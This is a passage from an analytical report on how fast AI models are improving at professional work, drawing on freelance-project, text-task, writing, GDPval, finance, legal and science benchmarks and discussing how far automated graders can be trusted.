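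| Systems judged | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it exaggerated the improvement. From the earlier systems to Opus 4.8, the log-odds of success rose by about 1.0 according to people and about 2.0 according to the judge. Trends in other visual benchmarks may also be exaggerated if AI does the grading and nobody has checked its grades against people's on the newest models.

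The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at using 3D software. The threshold may have worked on earlier systems because their faults were easier to see. OpenAI had a milder problem with GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

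The critic that reviews Fable 5's work probably has the same weakness. The Center set the budgets so that most projects would finish before reaching the cap, and a project can finish early only if the critic approves it. People still rejected 84% of the results, so the critic must have approved many deliverables that a client would have sent back.

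## Writing and other text tasks across 22 job families

The Remote Labor Index does not cover content writing. The broadest evidence on text is a survey that Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group published in spring 2026 and revised in July. It applies one method to 22 job families, which makes it a more direct test than separate benchmarks of whether AI improves at the same speed in each.

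### How the survey worked

The researchers began with 18,786 O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 pick out those on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. About 63% passed. GPT-5 then turned each of these into six scenarios of roughly 150 words, each with all the information needed to produce a text-only answer. In one five-minute scenario, the task is to prepare three restaurant checks for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card. In a week-long one, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

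The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters were American workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, estimated how long the task would take a person, and rated answers from five models. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The July results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

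Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means most or all of the work needs redoing, and a score of 4 to 6 means it is useful after edits. A 7 means the answer is usable as is and minimally sufficient, an 8 means it is average quality, and a 9 means it is superior. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success. In the restaurant scenario, one poor answer listed half a plate of calamari at $6 on each of two checks, although the whole plate cost $6 after the discount.

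### Level and pace

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. The median scenario takes a person 2.75 hours. Requiring a slightly higher score changes the results considerably. For a three-hour task, the curves Mertens and colleagues fitted in March put 60% of answers at 7 or above, 49% at 8 or above and 25% at 9. The best models of mid-2024 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours if a 7 counts as success, but only nine minutes if success requires an 8. Time horizons from this survey therefore can't be compared with METR's.

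The pace of progress depends less on which of the three thresholds is used. On a three-hour task, models from 2025 beat earlier ones by about 8 percentage points at the lowest threshold, 9 at the middle one and 7 at the highest.

Frontier models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. That halving time should shorten as models improve. If the log-odds of success rise by d a year, the failure rate falls at a yearly rate of d times the success rate. With d at 0.41, the survey's figure for frontier models, the halving time is 2.6 years at 65% success and approaches 1.7 years as success nears 100%.

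The survey's newest models date from August 2025, so it excludes the 2026 models behind the recent results in software and freelance work. If the trend continued, frontier models would now succeed on about 80% of the 1.5-hour tasks. Murray reports a projected success rate of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030. The researchers treat their projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

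### Differences between job families

The March version of the study, based on the first 17,205 ratings, gives the following results. Slopes are per tenfold increase in task length.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 120 | 72.5% | −0.13 (0.58) |
| Construction and Extraction | 210 | 71.0% | 0.23 (0.32) |
| Transportation and Material Moving | 245 | 70.6% | −0.02 (0.25) |
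| Personal Care and Service | 485 | 68.9% | −0.93 (0.27) |
| Production | 185 | 68.6% | −0.11 (0.27) |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 1,395 | 65.9% | −0.20 (0.12) |
| Food Preparation and Serving | 835 | 65.5% | −0.01 (0.17) |
| Building and Grounds Cleaning | 140 | 65.0% | 0.04 (0.31) |
| Healthcare Support | 475 | 63.8% | −0.12 (0.23) |
| Office and Administrative Support | 1,865 | 63.2% | −0.17 (0.10) |
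| Sales and Related | 855 | 62.6% | −0.25 (0.15) |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 40 | 62.5% | 0.72 (0.79) |
| Community and Social Service | 720 | 62.2% | −0.25 (0.16) |
| Protective Service | 210 | 61.4% | 0.16 (0.22) |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 1,615 | 60.4% | −0.28 (0.14) |
| Business and Financial Operations | 1,475 | 56.7% | −0.20 (0.12) |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% | −0.25 (0.09) |
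| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 1,035 | 55.2% | −0.41 (0.12) |
| Architecture and Engineering | 580 | 52.8% | −0.45 (0.18) |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | −0.31 (0.10) |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 595 | 51.8% | −0.18 (0.16) |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | −0.04 (0.32) |

In the July revision, which had more than three times as many ratings, Legal rose to 49.8% and Installation, Maintenance, and Repair fell to 69.0%. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle as a sample grows if part of the original spread was chance. The first figure for installation and repair was based on 120 ratings, or about 24 scenarios with five answers each. The 10-point lead of Office and Administrative Support over Management is harder to dismiss as chance because each has nearly 1,900 ratings.

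The high scores for manual occupations apply only to the text part of those jobs. One example the researchers gave GPT-5 for screening scenarios is a home health aide whose task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress. A written procedure for helping someone eat would cover at most 10% of that task. The 71% for Construction and Extraction likewise reflects only written work.

Computer and Mathematical occupations also rank only 17th of the 22, although software is among AI's strongest fields on benchmarks. The models had no tools and could not run code, which removed much of their advantage in programming. Raters may also differ in strictness, so a lawyer might reject an answer of a quality that a mechanic would accept. Taken at face value, the July gap between Legal and Installation is 0.81 in log-odds, or about two years of progress at the survey's pace, but it is unclear how much of that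 comes from AI and how much from the raters.

Murray infers from the gap in success rates that AI is advancing at different speeds across occupations. But each success rate is an average over models from 2023 to 2025, so it could be the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly at that job family's tasks.

The March estimates from Mertens and colleagues don't establish their further claim that the slopes differ sharply between families. If every family had a slope of about −0.23, chance would spread the 22 estimates about as widely as the table shows (a chi-squared statistic of 22 on 21 degrees of freedom). Personal Care and Service is the only clear outlier, and one outlier of that size among 22 families is not very surprising. The near-zero slope for Legal is so uncertain that the true slope could be steeper than any other in the table except the one for Personal Care.

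### Whether job families improve at the same speed

An appendix to the study compares models from before 2025 with newer ones within each job family. Mertens and colleagues used only tasks that both groups of models had attempted, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain the gains. The gains were similar in most families. The researchers don't name the exceptions in the text or the caption, and suggest only that those families' tasks may have a different structure. Measuring the gains in log-odds or percentage points makes little difference here, because the two scales are nearly proportional between 50% and 70%.

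This supports the shared-rate hypothesis to the extent that the survey could have detected different rates. Over all models and families, log-odds rose by 0.38 a year, with a standard error of 0.013. The standard error for a single family is larger, and is inversely proportional to the square root of that family's share of the ratings. The table below assumes that each family kept its March share and truly improved by 0.38 a year.

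| Job family | Share of ratings | Yearly gains the survey might show (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 11% | 0.31 to 0.46 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 6% | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Legal | 1.5% | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 0.7% | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 0.2% | −0.15 to 0.91 |

The survey would usually detect a difference of about 40% in the speed of progress between two of the largest families, so a twofold difference between Management and Office and Administrative Support is unlikely. It could reliably distinguish Legal from the large families only if progress on legal work had almost stopped. The real precision is somewhat worse than these ranges suggest, because comparing only matched tasks leaves fewer ratings.

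Careless rating can also make progress look slower. The measured gain was 0.41 a year among raters who passed all four attention checks and 0.34 among those who failed one, a difference too large to be chance. Inattentive raters are worse at telling good answers from bad ones, so AI would appear to improve more slowly in any occupation whose raters took less care.

A more serious problem is that the survey's design makes the job families alike. In every family, the model reads a short scenario and writes at most 700 words, without files, software or a client to question. In skills and tools, this is close to a single domain, short professional writing, applied to 22 subjects. Similar gains across subjects are good evidence that AI's progress in this kind of writing extends beyond a few professions, but weak evidence that AI will improve as fast at design or laboratory work as at software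 work.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways automation might arrive, a "crashing wave" and a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so models do nearly all tasks below some length and almost none above it. As models improve, that length increases, and people whose tasks were just beyond it see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success depends little on length, and each new generation of models does somewhat better on both short and long tasks. In Murray, Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks over a few people while a tide rises around everyone.

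A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 34% of ten-hour tasks with the software slope of −1.08, and on 53% with the survey's slope of −0.27. The survey's smaller decline fits the tide pattern, while METR's data fit the wave pattern.

The slope determines how many different tasks AI overtakes at about the same time, but how abruptly it overtakes any one task depends on d, the yearly rise in log-odds. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a rise of 4.4, which takes almost 11 years at the survey's rate of 0.41 and about two and a half years at software's rate of 1.8. A rising tide could therefore be fast, as the researchers acknowledge. The extra warning they expect workers to get depends on slow growth as well as a flat curve.

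Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones. Their slope in the March data was −0.36, compared with −0.26 for smaller models. Newer models, however, beat older ones by about the same amount at every length, with slopes of −0.31 and −0.32. Building bigger models would thus help least in occupations with long tasks, although Mertens and colleagues have not yet measured how much of the overall progress came from size.

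### Why the curve is flatter than in software

METR's set includes tasks that take people only seconds. Almost any model can do these, which might steepen the curve. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the software slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

Errors in the time estimates could also flatten the slope, since the raters worked from a short description and didn't time anyone. In a simulation, the researchers started with the software slope and added random errors to the survey's task lengths. The slope did not flatten to −0.27 until the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. Pooling many models into one curve could have the same effect, but the curves for individual models were not systematically steeper.

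The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, and one bug can ruin hours of work. A project update or lesson plan can contain a weak paragraph and still be acceptable. The researchers say that longer documents may add few steps that depend on one another.

The 700-word limit may instead explain the flat curve. A training specialist who spends a week on a leadership programme produces much more than two pages, and much of that time would go into details that an outline leaves open. The survey pairs the human time for the whole job with an AI answer that is closer to a summary, which makes long tasks look easier than they are and flattens the curve. The limit probably has little effect on a five-minute restaurant check. It could account for much of the contrast with METR, and a fair test would need full-length deliverables.

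Other features of the design raise the success rates. Each scenario contains all the necessary information, which someone would have to gather at work. The screening removed tasks for which GPT-4 rated a language model as little use, and the researchers suspect that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit for surveys may also be harder to automate. The design's effect on measured growth is less clear. It could understate growth, because a test without tools or long answers misses much of the improvement in newer models. Mertens warns in Murray against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that employers can or should automate.

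### Blind comparisons of AI and professional prose

A minimally sufficient memo is a low standard for a novelist or essayist. A fair comparison between AI and professional writers also has to hide who wrote what, because readers mark down work they believe a machine wrote. In experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

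Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared 28 writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training against three language models. The writers and models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the results in pairs without knowing their source. When the models worked from a prompt alone, 28 expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. As a group, 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

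A similar experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), included 516 college-educated general readers. On writing quality, MFA-trained readers favoured human excerpts over prompted AI excerpts by about eight to one, while general readers favoured the AI excerpts by 1.8 to one. The MFA-trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The general readers' kappa was 0.08, so their individual tastes varied widely despite their overall preference for AI.

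Experts and lay readers seem to look for different things in a story. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed the preferences of 101 people across 1,471 stories. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared about how a story develops its themes, varies its rhetoric and handles emotion. So whether AI has caught up with professional writers depends on the customer. Prose that a literary editor would reject may be good enough for a company buying product descriptions.

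Results with whole stories also favour AI among ordinary readers. In an August 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*, readers rated AI short stories as more engaging than human ones. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) links the study to Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, 1,682 people took part, and the AI stories did best when readers wrongly believed that a person had written them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), blind human raters scored stories on 11 dimensions. Scores differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in AI's favour.

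Shorter samples are easier for AI. In a newspaper quiz, readers struggled to tell passages by Claude Opus 4.5 from ones by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk objected that voice and argument in literature build up over thousands of words, not within a paragraph. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* calls the quiz a deeply defective experiment, but concedes that most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing. None of these comparisons tests a book, where keeping a plot or argument consistent may be the hardest part.

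### Whether prose has improved as fast as code

Each of these experiments compares AI with people at a single point in time. They use different judges, texts and models, so nobody can fit a growth rate to their results. The claim that AI's prose is improving more slowly than its code is based mostly on the impressions of heavy users.

Romero (2025), in *Why AI Isn't Getting Better at Writing*, described a plateau in April 2025. A year later, *The AI perception gap* (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that writing was not among the areas with the most dramatic gains. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* compares writing with code. Its author had expected far more progress in non-fiction by 2026, and notes that some of the models best known for their writing, such as GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, are now old. Since around the time those models were released, the post says, models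 have gone from "okay to superhuman" in coding and mathematics.

*Fabula* (2026), a project to build a writing assistant with professional writers, lists familiar complaints about AI prose, including clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings. It also says that newer models' creative writing appears to be improving. However, its main example is a fine-tuning experiment, which shows what special training can do, not how fast ordinary models are improving.

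Training base models to follow instructions or reason may limit how well they write prose. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) had models continue professional short stories and measured how predictable each continuation was. The models' versions were consistently more predictable than the originals. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for their base models, and wider in fiction than in other kinds of text. Less predictable writing also tended to score higher for quality, up to a point.

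This and the reversal in expert opinion after fine-tuning suggest that the models can write better prose than they normally do. If so, writing lags behind code partly because of what developers have chosen to train for. A change in training could then close much of the gap quickly, which a trend line through past models would not predict.

Tracking prose quality over time would require blind expert panels for each new generation of models, which is expensive. AI judges are cheaper but can't yet replace the panels. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found that AI judges' scores differed significantly from human ratings of the same stories on all 11 dimensions. On some dimensions, the AI judge gave every AI-written story the same score regardless of which model wrote it, so those scores could not have shown improvement from one model to the next.

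## Documents, spreadsheets and data analysis in professional occupations

Mertens and colleagues limited AI models to 700 words of plain text, but office work usually produces a finished file, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, requires such files. The best models now match or beat professionals on most of its tasks, but they fail most freelance projects.

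### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on computers, meaning that GPT-4o classed at least 60% of their O*NET tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. The occupations include software developers, lawyers and financial analysts, as well as nurses, film editors and concierges.

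Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. About two thirds of the tasks come with reference files. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, but a few long ones raise that figure. Most published results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, in which the median task takes five hours.

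Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good. In the original tests, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, while graders choosing at random would agree about half the time.

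### Results from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The scores below count both wins and ties. They come from Patwardhan and colleagues, Gizbot's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT 5.2 with long context reasoning* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Results published | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
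| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

An update that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, put the best model at roughly 74%.

Reports often mix up wins alone with wins plus ties. The original paper calls GPT-4o's 12.5% a "win rate", which it defines as wins alone. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* gives almost the same figure, 12.4%, for wins and ties together, so the paper's figure probably includes ties. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, which probably does mean wins alone. Epoch AI charts wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option,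 so one model can appear with two scores. Counting ties also changes the score that indicates parity, since a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55% if a tenth of comparisons were ties.

From GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the log-odds of a win or tie rose by 3.7, or about 1.9 a year. That is close to the pace in software (about 1.8) and freelance projects (about 2.0). The log-odds rose by about 1.2 a year up to GPT-5 and 3 a year afterwards.

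Some of the later gains may have been easy to get. Black squares spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a prompt that told the model to check its files. With the prompt, the model looked at its own deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A newer model that checks its files without being told would gain those points without understanding the profession any better.

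Progress on this test has since become harder to see. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points, a gap that could be due to chance on a 220-task test. Disagreement among graders also limits how high a score can go. When other experts reviewed deliverables where GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version 23% of the time. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra list no score on the original GDPval, so the April figures appear to be the latest.

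### Usable work and the cost of checking

A deliverable can lose the comparison and still be usable. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that would be catastrophic.

An employer who can't tell in advance which of an AI's work will be unfit has to check all of it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 did the tasks about 90 times as fast as a person. But if the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the AI's version is worse, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI. With GPT-5.5's success rate and GPT-5's speed, the same formula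 gives 2.3 times as fast. Even if the AI's version were never worse, the work would go only 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes.

### Versions with AI judges

OpenAI's automated grader for the public tasks agreed with experts 66% of the time. It agreed less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that AI models tend to favour their own output.

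The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a separate version with AI judges, described in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Models get a command line and a web browser, and the judges compare pairs of deliverables to produce Elo ratings. Ratings from different versions can't be combined into a trend because the scale has changed several times. Gemini 3 Pro was at first the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a panel of judges and set human work at 1,000. Claude Opus 4.8's rating was 1,890 on the old scale and 1,600 on the new one. The current version fixes a DeepSeek model at 1,600, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866.

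AI judges also seem to exaggerate differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists ratings of 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 962 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the scale that sets human work at 1,000. These ratings imply that the judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work to a professional's about 94% of the time and Gemini's about 45%. The two models scored 85% and 67% on the original GDPval, so the gap between them is about three times as large in log-odds with AI judges. Different scaffolds may explain some of this increase, but the Center for AI Safety's automated judge similarly exaggerated progress on freelance projects.

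### Differences between occupations

In 2025, Opus 4.1's results on GDPval ranged from 81% for counter and rental clerks to 2% for audio and video technicians, according to Gizmodo. The model scored high for software developers and low for pharmacists and financial managers. According to Transformer, it also scored high for editors, but only 17% for film and video editors. GDPval places both kinds of editor in the same sector, so the form of the work seems to matter more than the industry.

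These scores are rough because each occupation has only five tasks. The 2% for audio and video technicians is about one favourable verdict in 45, and replacing a single task could move an occupation's score by up to 20 points.

OpenAI's later announcements give only overall scores, so nobody can yet measure whether the occupations with low scores have caught up. The best overall score rose by 1.8 in log-odds between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.5. The table below adds the same amount to each occupation's log-odds to show what the scores would be if every occupation had progressed equally.

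| Occupation | Opus 4.1 in 2025 | April 2026, assuming equal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% | 96% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76% | 95% |
| Film and video editors | 17% | 56% |
| Industrial engineers | 17% | 56% |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% | 11% |

The overall GDPval score can't show whether AI has made progress in media work. Even if the three weakest occupations in the table had not improved, GPT-5.5 could still have reached 84.9% by averaging 90% in the other 41.

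AI may also improve suddenly in some occupations where it does poorly. Opus 4.1 could not open audio or video files directly, which alone would explain much of its failure at a technician's work. A developer can remove an obstacle like that in a single release. There was a similarly abrupt improvement in reading printed sheet music, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 on one test and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, scored 0.84.

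### Differences between file types

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates for different kinds of deliverable.

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| Spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Slides | 48% | – |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

AI does worst on plain text here, although raters in the survey by Mertens and colleagues found 60% of AI text answers usable. The two tests use different standards, since a usable answer can still be worse than an experienced professional's. The Decoder suggests that graders favor good layout even when the content is no better, which would put plain text at a disadvantage. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks come from different occupations than the others, so the format may not be the cause of the weaker results.

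If layout sways graders, some of the improvement on GDPval comes from better formatting. Opus 4.1 led the 2025 results mainly because its work looked better, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. An employer who needs correct figures more than attractive slides might have ranked GPT-5 first.

### Data analysis

Data analysis means turning a dataset into an answer, a chart or a working model. It overlaps with software development because agents do most of it in code. But a program that runs without errors can still use the wrong method or bad data, and automatic tests may not catch the mistake.

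On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 40.9% in September. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.7%. OpenAI also tested the two GPT models on other work, so the gain from one to the other can be compared across domains.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows in office software (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
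| Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 0.87 |
| Data science | 30.5% | 40.9% | 0.46 |
| Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 0.10 |

These gains appear to differ. If each test had 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference between data science and design, but probably not the one between office workflows and design. However, a single release is a poor guide to the long-run rate of progress. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, so the pattern may reflect what the company worked on that summer.

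Real analysis also involves finding the relevant data. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to test this. Agents must sort through thousands of messy files and reconcile the demands of several stakeholders before they produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. Artificial Analysis listed the leading models close together in autumn 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,811, Opus 5.5 at 1,796 and Fable 5.2 at 1,781. Its narrower AA-AnalystAgent test consists of quantitative questions that a business analyst would answer from spreadsheets and documents.

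Long documents remain difficult for AI models. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can reason over professional documents and satisfy detailed criteria. OpenAI reports scores of 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can still save time by letting an agent do part of the job. OpenAI's finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms totalling 71,637 pages, and says this made the work two weeks faster than the year before.

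### Banking, consulting and law

GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on OpenAI's internal investment-banking modelling tasks but 31.3% on its internal management consulting tasks. OpenAI built the two sets separately and may have made one much harder, so the gap does not show that AI is far better at banking than at consulting. GPT-5.5 scored only 60.0% on another finance test, FinanceAgent. In FrontierFinance, AI-built financial models often needed substantial repair.

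Legal tests can be stricter still. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal software company Harvey. The test has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, and an agent gets no credit for work that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. A model might therefore score lower in law than in banking simply because one serious error loses more credit in the legal test.

Ranking these professions fairly would require similar tasks and the same rules for all of them. APEX-Agents comes closer to this, giving agents long tasks in professional-services settings that require them to move between realistic applications.

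The choice of test affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. GPT-5.6 Sol came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5. Its log-odds were higher by 0.23 on GDP.pdf and 0.51 on the consulting tasks, while its lead in GDPval-AA ratings is equivalent to a log-odds difference of 1.46. Judges who compare two deliverables side by side may consistently prefer the slightly better one, even when the improvement is too small to turn a failure into a success.

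### Why GDPval and freelance tests disagree

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on 39% of GDPval tasks but on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests use a similar standard of success, so the standard explains little of the difference.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points to a difference in context. It describes freelance briefs as underspecified, whereas GDPval's requests are detailed and self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

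Context can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed on some freelance projects with very detailed briefs, such as the one for the bathroom and floor plan. Windfall Trust also mentions multiple attempts, but the main GDPval scores don't depend on picking the best one, because experts graded each attempt separately. OpenAI chose the best of four attempts only in its experiment with prompts and scaffolding.

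The kind of deliverable probably matters more. GDPval includes a little media work, with the same detailed requests and expert grading as the rest, and Opus 4.1 did badly on it, scoring 2% for audio and video technicians. The best agents achieved about the same on freelance projects that year. Most GDPval deliverables are documents and spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models, which the AI has to check by eye or ear. The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing.

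Freelance projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with five for GDPval tasks. Success on GDPval falls steadily as tasks get longer, so length may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain much, since AI did no worse on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones.

Both tests include GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which allows a rough comparison of growth rates. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, log-odds rose by 2.2 on GDPval and by 1.4 on freelance projects. GPT-5 completed only 4 freelance projects and GPT-5.5 only 15, so chance could explain the gap between the two increases. But the Center for AI Safety's improved set-up probably inflated the freelance increase.

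If both kinds of work improve at about 2.0 a year, scores on freelance projects will reach GPT-5.5's GDPval score around spring 2028, two years after GPT-5.5 achieved it. If the slower rise of 1.4 between these two models is a better estimate, the lag is longer and still growing.

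## Scientific and mathematical research

Scientists do much of the same desk work as the professionals in GDPval, but they also prove theorems and run experiments. They use AI mostly for the desk work. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 48.1% of those in Claude Code and 33.7% of those in the ordinary Claude app, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

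### Expert questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that searching the web helps little. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%. The scores below are from Epoch AI's tests.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% |
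| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, and o1 passed the experts 18 months later. By mid-2025 the test barely distinguished between the best models. The last three models in the table are within 3 points of one another, or about six questions, a gap that chance alone could produce. A stronger model could gain only a few more points, and some of those may be on flawed questions. GPQA therefore can't show whether progress on expert questions has slowed or sped up since then.

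Models still had room to improve on other knowledge tests in 2026. SecureBio, which tests models for their potential to help with biological misuse, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every earlier model on three of its four knowledge benchmarks (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). But answering questions is a small part of a scientist's job, and Epoch AI cautions that even a perfect GPQA score would not mean a model could replace a scientist.

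### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians also ran short of tests with known answers after GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Unsolved problems are a better test of the newest models because the models cannot have memorised the answers.

In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt treated gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a baseline for what frontier models could do. Models had also helped with a few open problems. By late March 2026, AI tools had helped solve around 50 of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026). In August, OpenAI published results from an internal version of Astra on ten major open problems. The tokens needed to solve them would have cost roughly $2,000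 in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

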